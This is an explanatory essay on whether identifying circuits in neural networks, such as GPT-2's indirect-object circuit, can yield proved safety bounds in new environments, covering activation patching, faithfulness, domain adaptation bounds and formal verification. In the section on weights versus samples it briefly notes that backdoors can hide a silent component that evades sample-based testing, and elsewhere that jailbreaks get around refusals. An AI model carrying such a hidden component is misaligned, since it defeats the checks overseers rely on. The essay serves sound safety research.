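# Can identifying the causal parts of a neural network bound its behaviour in new environments?

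## Circuits, interventions and safety bounds: the basic ideas

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks. Researchers look for the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, which they call a circuit. They test their guesses by altering those parts and seeing how this affects the output.

Part of the field's appeal is that it might help make AI systems safer. Developers test these systems before release, but users give them inputs that no tester tried. If engineers knew which mechanism produced a behaviour, they might be able to predict what the system would do on those inputs. Ideally, knowing a circuit would support a guarantee, meaning a proved upper limit on how often the system breaks some requirement in an untested environment. Whether this is possible depends on what experiments on circuits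 measure and what a guarantee must contain.

### A network as an object of experiment

A neural network computes its output in many small steps. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position separately. Each head and MLP block reads from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it.

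A network's computation graph has a node for each component and an edge for each route from one component's output to another's input. A node's activations are the values it produces on a given input.

Researchers can run causal experiments on a neural network because they can read any activation exactly, overwrite it with any other value, and let the rest of the computation run from there. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the study of weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables so precisely. A researcher with a network's weights can separate cause from coincidence by setting the suspected cause and rerunning the model, without the trial a medical researcher would need. In one sense, then, all the causal facts are already available, as millions of multiplications and additions. The hard part is finding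 a description short enough for a person to use, and knowing on which inputs it holds.

### The indirect object identification task

The field's best-known worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), can be solved by choosing whichever of the two names appears only once.

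Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because "Mary" only has to outscore "John", not every other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is 79.7%. The gap probably comes from different scoring and prompts, so even for a behaviour this small, whether the model counts as capable depends on how it is tested.

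### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest causal experiment is ablation, which means switching off a component and observing how the network's behaviour changes. There are several ways to switch a component off, and the choice matters. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that the last two methods remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs and leave in place whatever is constant.

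Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name has been repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

Activation patching is more selective. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, such as the Mary and John sentence, and the researcher stores all the activations. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant clue, such as one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. In the third, the researcher copies a chosen component's activation from one run into the other, lets everything downstream recompute, and measures the logit difference.

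Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of copying. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. The two methods can give different results. If an output C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact. A researcher who only noised components one at a time would then conclude that neither matters.

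Patching can also target a single edge. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas patching an edge changes the input to only one later component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets out this distinction formally. Wang and colleagues used a version of edge patching, called path patching, to work out which attention heads feed into which.

All such results depend on the prompts used. Patching between the Mary and John sentence and a version with the two roles swapped reveals components that track which name is the indirect object, but not components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the model relies on them heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that activation patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used in the experiment.

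### Circuits and faithfulness

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour backwards from the output. Three heads, called name movers, copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the final position, which raises its logit. They copy "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from the repeated name (S stands for the subject, John). The S-inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads. Counting each head only at the token positions where it matters, the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

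To check a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. How closely the two match is called the circuit's faithfulness. The IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads in this test, so the 87% includes the contribution of the MLP blocks, which kept running.

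A faithfulness score is an average over stated inputs, so a circuit can score well and still fail on particular prompts. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. Scores also depend on which edges are kept when the circuit is run alone. In Makou and colleagues' own experiments on a copying task, keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, rather than only the edges the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

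Redundancy causes a different problem. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit passed this test on random subsets, but a search for the worst subset found one where the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect under study. So the circuit reproduces the behaviour well but does not contain everything in the model that can produce it. Different circuits can also pass the same tests, a problem with its own literature.

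### Causal abstraction, with a small example

Faithfulness concerns whether a set of parts is enough to reproduce the behaviour being studied. Causal abstraction is the theory of when those parts also carry out a particular algorithm. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models and requires that matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. To test the hypothesis, we can run the network on (4, 5, 6) and insert the activation at L into the run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds the sum of the first two digits, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap is an interchange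 intervention, which is activation patching used to test a specific prediction about the output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If L holds only x, and y reaches the output by another route, the network still adds correctly, so checking its answers would not reveal the mistake. But the swap now gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 instead of the predicted 12. Over all pairs of inputs, the two outputs match only when both inputs have the same y, so the accuracy is 10% and the hypothesis fails.

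Now suppose the researcher had used only test inputs with y = 2. The wrong hypothesis would have scored 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy is always measured over some distribution of swaps, as the formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* makes explicit, and a false account of the network can score perfectly on a narrow distribution.

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so before the swap researchers look for a change of coordinates, often a rotation of the activation space, that gathers the variable into one place. This search can find a variable that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects, and add a neuron that registers the subject's gender but connects to nothing downstream. Swaps along a direction halfway between that neuron and the model's own number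 direction change the verb as if gender determined whether it was singular or plural, although the model never uses gender for this purpose. Sutter and colleagues then found such features in real models, on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the model.

### Source, target and three kinds of change

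Researchers find and test a circuit on inputs drawn from a source distribution, P. Inputs in the new environment follow a target distribution, Q. For discrete inputs such as text, a distribution's support is the set of inputs with nonzero probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the general definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability. No amount of sampling from P gives direct evidence about inputs outside its support. Chen and Xia prove a version of this for older error bounds. When the target support extends beyond the source support, certain averages in those bounds can take any value because source data do not determine the quantities being averaged.

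Wang and colleagues illustrated the distinction with a test. Their circuit depends on detecting a repeated name, so they expected that repeating both names would cause the model to make mistakes. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. As a control, they inserted a sentence that repeated John instead.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Wrong name scores higher |
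|---|---|---|
| Original IOI sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The mildest kind of change keeps the same inputs and alters their proportions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, calls this subpopulation shift. If the source distribution has 99% original sentences and 1% sentences that repeat Mary, the model errs on about 0.9% of sentences overall. At equal proportions it errs on about 12%, although the sentences and the model are the same.

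A harder change introduces inputs that P never contained. *WILDS* calls this domain generalization, where training and test data come from separate domains, such as satellite images of different regions. The IOI study was actually a case of this, since none of the original templates repeated both names. Reweighting the source results could not have produced the 23.4% figure, which required running the new prompts.

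The network itself can also change, because developers often train a model further after someone has analysed it. Some studies find that the original circuit stays largely intact. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes GPT-2 small after further training on a task about which of two numbers is greater, and the circuit found afterwards resembled the known one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) surveys studies with more varied results. In one, further training strengthened an existing circuit, while in another it left an ability in place but bypassed it. High faithfulness after training doesn't show that the original circuit survived. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), circuits in the model Pythia-1.4B scored above 80% for faithfulness at nearly every stage of training, but the researchers searched for a new circuit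 at each stage, so the scores show only that some faithful circuit existed each time.

### The parts of a safety bound

A safety bound is a proved upper limit on how often, or how badly, a model breaks a requirement. A statement of the bound must specify the requirement, the set or distribution of inputs, the limit, and the proof or level of confidence behind it. If any of these is missing, the statement cannot be checked. For example, "The model is 99% safe" doesn't specify the inputs or give a proof or level of confidence.

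The IOI figures give a modest example. Suppose the requirement is that the right name outscores the wrong one, and the distribution is that of Wang and colleagues' sentence generator. They observed errors on 0.7% of 100,000 sentences. If the sentences were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the true error rate below 1.4% with 99.9% confidence. This bound requires no knowledge of circuits, but it applies only to the generator's distribution. On the sentences that repeat Mary, the error rate was about 17 times the limit, which doesn't contradict the bound because those sentences fall outside that distribution.

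Other bounds do reach a different distribution, at a price. The usual form in learning theory, which Chen and Xia extend, is

error on Q ≤ error on P + a measure of how far Q has moved from P.

The last term covers changes in the inputs and in the correct answers. Their version holds even where the supports of P and Q differ, provided the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. The bound relies on this smoothness assumption where no data has been collected. If the permitted rate of change is large, or Q is far from P, the bound can be too large to be useful.

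The examples so far are average-case bounds, which limit the share of inputs that go wrong. A worst-case bound covers every input in a stated set. The difference matters most when somebody chooses the inputs deliberately. A model with an error rate of one in a million may still fail every time on a particular prompt, and an attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly. A procedure that proves a property for every input in a set produces a certificate. Explanations can also be scored by their average or worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, but Geiger and colleagues also describe a version of approximate abstraction that uses the largest discrepancy, and they note that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input.

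A bound also differs from a prediction. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that repeating both names would hurt the model's performance, and it did, which is evidence for the circuit. But the circuit gave them no advance estimate of how much performance would drop and no upper limit on the drop, and they acknowledge that someone could have found the same prompts without it. A method whose predictions usually come true is valuable but may not justify a bound. A finding that merely held in one more test is weaker still, because it adds only one distribution to those already tested.

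### Why people hope that circuits will help

Behavioural testing cannot cover every possible input. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, and a billion tests would cover almost none of them. The weights are the same for every prompt, so someone who understood what they compute might be able to reason about all those prompts at once, much as a programmer can read a sorting routine and see that it works on lists nobody has ever sorted.

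Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the philosophical case for this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether the two pairs are alike in that respect. If the child does this with a general procedure for comparing relations, then the child should be able to do the same with arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. Knowing the algorithm therefore supports expectations about new cases that a list of past successes does not. But those expectations hold only if the system recognises the new input as an instance of the old problem and feeds it into the same procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard also raise the possibility that a causal variable exists only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find it, and they treat prediction after further training as a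 separate challenge.

The IOI study gives some support to that worry. In the sentences that repeat both names, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". That pattern occurs neither in the original sentences nor in the reference sentences used for ablation, and Wang and colleagues place it outside their analysis. Similarly, the backup name movers do little in normal operation but take over the copying when the main heads fail. The weights were the same throughout, but which of them mattered changed, and researchers select a circuit by observing which weights matter on P.

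## The argument from a circuit to a bound, premise by premise

Three premises would be enough to turn a finding about a circuit into a safety bound. Write M(x) for the full model's output on an input x, and C(x) for the circuit's output when researchers run it alone and ablate the rest of the network. Outputs here are numbers or lists of numbers, such as logits, and the requirement rules some of them out as unsafe. The premises concern a set of inputs, Z:

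1. On every input in Z, the circuit's output is within a distance δ of the model's output.
2. On every input in Z, the circuit's output is at least a distance m from any unsafe output, and m is greater than δ.
3. An input from the new environment, Q, lies in Z except with probability at most η.

It follows that the model breaks the requirement on Q with probability at most η. For any input x in Z, every unsafe output is at least m away from C(x), and M(x) is at most δ away from C(x). Since δ is smaller than m, M(x) cannot be an unsafe output. The model can therefore fail only on inputs outside Z, which Q produces with probability at most η.

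In the indirect object task, an output is unsafe if the wrong name scores at least as high as the right one. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is at least 2 throughout Z and never differs from the model's by more than 1.5. Then the model's logit difference is at least 0.5, so the right name scores higher.

The proof works for any function C, even one that has nothing to do with the model's internal mechanism, so its usefulness depends on whether researchers can establish the premises. If C is the whole model, δ is zero and the second premise is the original problem. A very small circuit is easier to reason about but usually matches the model less well. The approach helps only if some circuit in between makes both premises easier to prove than the requirement itself, and such a circuit may not exist.

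### Does the circuit match the model on every input?

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the first premise an exact form. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's at every point of a stated region, with the ablated components fixed at stated values. To certify this, they join the circuit to a copy of the full network and analyse the two together, so certification still requires reasoning about the whole model.

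Published faithfulness scores are much weaker evidence because they are averages. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the worst cases. For each of three known circuits, they took 1,000 task inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs, used the corrupted inputs for resample ablation, and compared the circuit with the model on all one million pairs. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the IOI circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64.

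The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active when the object is romantic. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might produce even worse cases. This test was harsher than the original tests because the corrupted sentences could differ from the clean ones in object and place as well as in names. For a second circuit, which completes the documentation of Python functions, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted input with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean input didn't contain it. The third circuit, which compares two numbers, did better. Its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

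The "file" case shows that the replacement values can themselves cause a mismatch. Ablation changes the signals that reach the circuit's own components, so those components compute under conditions that never arise in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits on their faithfulness scores and on how often each gave the model's answer on fresh prompts. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the higher score gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. In a separate test on edited versions of the number-comparison circuit, that rate was 4.4% with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.

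Geng and colleagues' measure of agreement also relies on resample ablation, so it is not a neutral view of the mechanism. The results still matter for the first premise, because any value of δ is specific to one way of ablating the rest of the network, and the circuit with the best score may not be the one with the fewest mismatches.

Proving that circuit discovery is stable doesn't establish this premise either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers such proofs, relative to a stated threat model and dataset, but a search could return the same circuit every time and that circuit could still differ from the model by more than δ.

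### Margins and the set Z

The second premise compares the smallest margin in Z with the largest mismatch, so the IOI circuit's average logit difference, about 3.1, is not enough to show that the premise holds. The model itself picks the wrong name on a small share of the original sentences. The first two premises cannot both hold on those sentences, so Z has to exclude them and η has to include them. The model's own lead is smaller on the sentences that repeat Mary, so a circuit that closely matches the model has much less margin over the mismatch there.

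The argument also can't establish whether the model fails on an input where the circuit has too little margin. The model may be safe there, so the true failure rate can be far below η.

The third premise is about the world rather than the network. If engineers can collect inputs from Q and check whether each belongs to Z, they can estimate η by counting. They could also have the system run this check and decline any input outside Z, which would replace possible failures with refusals. But past counts are little help in predicting what happens when users search for inputs that cause failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative guarantees, adds that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that the distribution will shift.

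### What tests on the source distribution give

Researchers usually have test results on P but no proof about every input in a set. A mismatch is an input on which the circuit's output differs from the model's by more than δ. If we assume for now that the circuit has enough margin everywhere, the model can fail only on mismatches.

Suppose 3,000 independent tests on P find no mismatch. If the true mismatch probability were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)^3000, which falls to 5% when ε is about 0.001. So, with 95% confidence, the mismatch probability under P is at most about 0.1%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general result of this kind for percentiles. In the simplest case, the largest divergence among 3,000 samples is at least the true 99.9th percentile with probability 1 − 0.999^3000, about 95%.

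There are two simple ways to carry this figure over to Q. One assumes that no input is more than B times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of all the mismatched inputs gives

Q(mismatch) ≤ B × P(mismatch) ≤ Bε.

The other uses the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. The mismatched inputs are one such set, so

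Q(mismatch) ≤ P(mismatch) + distance ≤ ε + distance.

| Tests on P without a mismatch | ε at 95% confidence | Bound on Q if B = 50 | Bound on Q if the distance is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50% | 31% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 30.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 30.001% |

More testing tightens the first bound in proportion but barely affects the second. If Q contains inputs outside the support of P, no finite B exists, so the first bound no longer applies. The second still holds, but under it every one of those inputs could be a mismatch. If 30% of the target inputs lie outside the support of P, the distance is at least 0.3.

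*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a family of bounds that includes the density-ratio bound as its extreme case. Another bound in the family uses the average of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) over target inputs instead of its maximum. It limits the mismatch probability to the square root of the product of that average and ε. With an average ratio of 5 and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 7%. This bound helps when the ratio is very large on a few rare inputs and modest elsewhere.

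Mansour and colleagues also show that their bounds are nearly tight. Their construction raises the probability of the inputs on which a classifier errs and lowers the probability of all the others. With the density ratio, the same construction gives an exact result. If mismatches have probability 0.1% under P, some Q with B = 50 has a mismatch rate of exactly 5%, so nobody can improve on Bε without knowing more about where the mismatches are.

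A finite B is a stronger assumption than it looks. If a measurement follows a bell curve under both P and Q, with the same width but slightly different centres, the ratio grows without limit in one tail. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies a version that limits the ratio in both directions, which no two different bell curves satisfy. It also shows that a fixed limit becomes more restrictive as the number of measured variables grows, because each variable can add information about which distribution an input came from. Similarly, if each token in a text can be up to 1.1 times as likely under Q as under P, given the tokens before it, the ratio for a 100-token prompt can reach about 13,800.

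D'Amour and colleagues' results also suggest a way to test the assumption that the ratio lies between 1/50 and 50. If it does, no classifier can distinguish source inputs from target inputs with more than about 98% accuracy when there are equal numbers of each. A classifier that reliably does better refutes the assumption.

Engineers could do all of these calculations without a circuit, by running the same 3,000 tests on the model alone, looking for violations of the requirement, and carrying the result over to Q in the same way. One practical advantage of comparing the model with a circuit is that a single set of comparisons can serve several requirements. But as long as the evidence for the match comes from samples of P, the comparison doesn't bound behaviour in new environments any better than testing the model alone.

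### The classical theory of domain adaptation

Learning theorists study the same move from P to Q under the name domain adaptation. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one group's email that has to work for a new user. The first bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, is

error on Q ≤ error on P + d₁(P, Q) + the difference between the correct answers on P and on Q.

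Here d₁ is twice the total variation distance, so the bound is looser than the one above. The last term allows for the same input having different correct labels in the two environments, as when one user considers a newsletter spam and another doesn't. To apply the theorem to a circuit, we can define a classifier that outputs 1 wherever the circuit and model mismatch, and set the correct label to 0 for every input. The last term is then zero, and the theorem bounds the mismatch probability on Q.

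Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples from arbitrary distributions don't give an accurate estimate of d₁, and that d₁ includes differences between P and Q on every possible set of inputs, even sets where the classifier could never go wrong. Their second bound therefore includes only differences on the sets where two classifiers from a chosen class can disagree. Researchers can estimate this narrower divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

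The second bound has two further terms. One, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Measuring it requires correct answers on Q. The other term accounts for sampling error and grows with the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a VC dimension of one million, this term alone stays above 0.1 until researchers have about 80 billion inputs from each distribution.

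Checking a circuit against its model doesn't require labels, whereas measuring a spam filter's errors for a new user requires that user to label emails. Anyone can run the circuit and the model on a new input and compare the outputs. With a few thousand inputs from Q, engineers could count mismatches directly, without estimating a divergence. Bounds of this type matter when those inputs are not yet available, as is usually the case for a guarantee about a new environment.

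A network's behaviour need not carry over to a new environment just because its weights stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that supports this. Source inputs sit at odd multiples of a tiny number and all have the answer 0, while target inputs sit at even multiples and all have the answer 1. A single unchanging rule gives both sets of answers, and the points alternate so finely that every interval contains nearly the same share of each set. Yet the threshold classifier that is perfect on the source inputs is wrong on almost all the target inputs. The researchers prove that an unchanging rule and this kind of similarity do not together guarantee success for any learning method that sees no target answers.

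### A network with a silent neuron

A network small enough to write on one line has the same problem:

M(x) = x + 10·ReLU(x − 1).

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has one neuron, which computes ReLU(x − 1), and a direct connection that passes x to the output. Let P be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let the requirement be that the output never exceeds 4.

The neuron outputs 0 on every source input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace that 0 with another 0, so removing the neuron changes nothing. The circuit "x", which keeps only the direct connection, is therefore perfectly faithful on P and passes every interchange intervention between source inputs. But at x = 1.5 the circuit outputs 1.5 and the model outputs 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 6.5, which breaks the requirement.

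No amount of testing on [0, 1] would reveal this. If the 10 were replaced with any other number a, the network would behave identically on every source input, but its output at 1.5 would become 1.5 + a/2, which could be any number depending on a. A researcher who forced the neuron to a value it never has on P, such as 0.5, would see the output rise by 5 and learn that the neuron can affect the output, but not which inputs activate it.

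Someone who reads the weights can answer that question. The gap between model and circuit is exactly 10·ReLU(x − 1), so it is at most 2 on [0, 1.2]. The circuit's output there is at most 1.2, which is at least 2.8 below the limit of 4. The first two premises therefore hold on Z = [0, 1.2], even though part of that set lies outside the support of P.

Now let Q be the uniform distribution on [0, 1.25]. Its total variation distance from P is 0.2, so 3,000 clean tests on P give a bound of 20.1%. The density ratio gives no bound. The bound from the weights is 4%, the share of Q above 1.2. If we extend Z to 1.25, the gap is at most 2.5 and the margin is at least 2.75, so the model never fails on Q.

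### Evidence from samples and evidence from weights

Circuit experiments are causal, but most average their results over a set of prompts, so they are still evidence from samples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, this is evidence that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it would do so for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute some of this to loose terminology in a young field rather than to unreliable findings.

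The weights determine the model's output on every input, so anyone who has them has all the information needed to settle the first two premises, and only the work of deriving the answer remains. Samples from P are not enough, because they don't determine the model's behaviour elsewhere, as the family of toy networks shows.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of neurons. The toy network has one neuron and two cases, on and off. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has as many as 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, although many of them may be impossible. Hadad and colleagues note that exact verification is possible for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built with ReLU, but that tools often use approximations to save computation. These approximations enclose the true output in a range that may be wider than necessary. Researchers are trying to reduce the computation with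 certificates over input regions and with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to shorten a calculation. Backdoors, in which an attacker deliberately hides a component like the silent neuron, make verification harder.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks methods of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10 and counts only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is level 9. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences by filling a template with random values, which resembles level 3. By this standard, more and better circuit experiments on P would leave researchers at the lower levels. To move up, they would have to use the weights or add assumptions about how P and Q are related.

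### Stating what counts as safe

Someone who could derive everything from the weights would still need to know what to prove. Hadad and colleagues describe a form of verification problem with two formulas, one for the inputs and one for unsafe outputs. The verifier determines whether any input that satisfies the first produces an output that satisfies the second. For the toy network, the formulas are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.2 and M(x) > 4. For the IOI task, the first specifies a list of sentences and the second specifies a logit difference of zero or less.

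Now suppose the requirement is that a chatbot never give harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Or one could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy often tracks harm in normal conditions and stops tracking it when a system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

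Ordinary software has the same difficulty. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, argues that verification is "merely expensive" once a good specification exists. Compilers and cryptographic libraries have such specifications, but most systems don't. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format. PDF readers repair faulty files in different ways, and in a large collection most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. The resulting specification matched neither what real readers do nor an agreed idea of what they should do. The essay predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will soon verify every compiler and then be held back by a lack of specifications.

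*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) similarly notes that conventional programs often have a natural specification, such as a requirement that they terminate, while it can be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. Some desirable properties of networks can still be stated formally.

AI can help write specifications, but the results need checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures come from a narrow evidence base, and the reviewers expect further studies to change many of the field's numbers substantially. Mistranslation matters because a proof about a mistranslated requirement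 can be valid without showing that the system meets the requirement people had in mind.

Narrower requirements are more promising. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. It also points out that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not collide with anything even if they cannot define correct object recognition.

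### Describing the environment in advance

A requirement about collisions or harm concerns what happens after the network produces its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore calls for a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. Any proof then holds relative to that description. If the description has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 0.1% chance of error per step and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

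*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of such proposals, illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to check that internal bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The tool did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a faulty transistor. By one analysis that the essay cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so verifying it leaves about 80% of the risk unaddressed. The essay also considers a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. Its designers cannot know where a reply will end up or whose minds they would have to model, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

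According to a reply published with the essay, the essay criticises aims more ambitious than those in the proposals. For example, checking whether a synthesiser is making a listed pathogen does not require simulating the human body. The objection is fair for narrow requirements, but it doesn't help with broad ones such as avoiding misinformation.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR AI, makes a different objection. Adding a world model and a specification moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the effort on analysing specific threats. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this kind of criticism by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both can be right, because explicit assumptions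 are easier to examine but a proof doesn't make them true.

Requirements that concern only the model's output avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a rule that a model must never print a particular password needs no world model. If a proof covers every prompt up to a stated length, and the system accepts nothing longer, then η is zero and nobody has to predict what users will type.

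## Whether the evidence singles out one circuit

The argument from a circuit to a bound assumes that the circuit is already known. In practice a search procedure has to pick one, and many circuits may pass the same tests. The choice doesn't affect the bound if these circuits all behave alike on every input, but if they agree only on the source distribution, someone who picks the wrong one will predict the wrong behaviour in the new environment.

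Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues use a looser version for interpretability. The evidence only has to narrow the possibilities to an equivalence class, a group of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Which hypotheses count as equivalent therefore depends on which experiments are available.

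In the network with a silent neuron, circuits with and without that neuron both match the model exactly on [0, 1], but only the circuit with the neuron still matches it above 1. Researchers often prefer the smaller of two equally faithful circuits, which here would mean choosing the one that doesn't match the model above 1.

Having several circuits can also be harmless. Suppose a network stores the same number x in two neurons and answers "yes" when their sum is positive. Each neuron is a separate circuit that, with the other neuron set to zero, gives the same answer as the whole network for every x.

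Extra assumptions sometimes restore uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn features from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different combinations, the method provably recovers each one, up to order and scale. For example, it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Recovering a concept also doesn't show that the model uses it.

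### What different experiments can establish

Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The bottom rung is association. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then information about refusal is present in that layer, but the model may not use it. The middle rung is intervention, where researchers change the activations and see whether the refusal rate changes. The top rung is counterfactual, where researchers take a single harmful prompt that the model answered and determine which change to its activations would have made it refuse.

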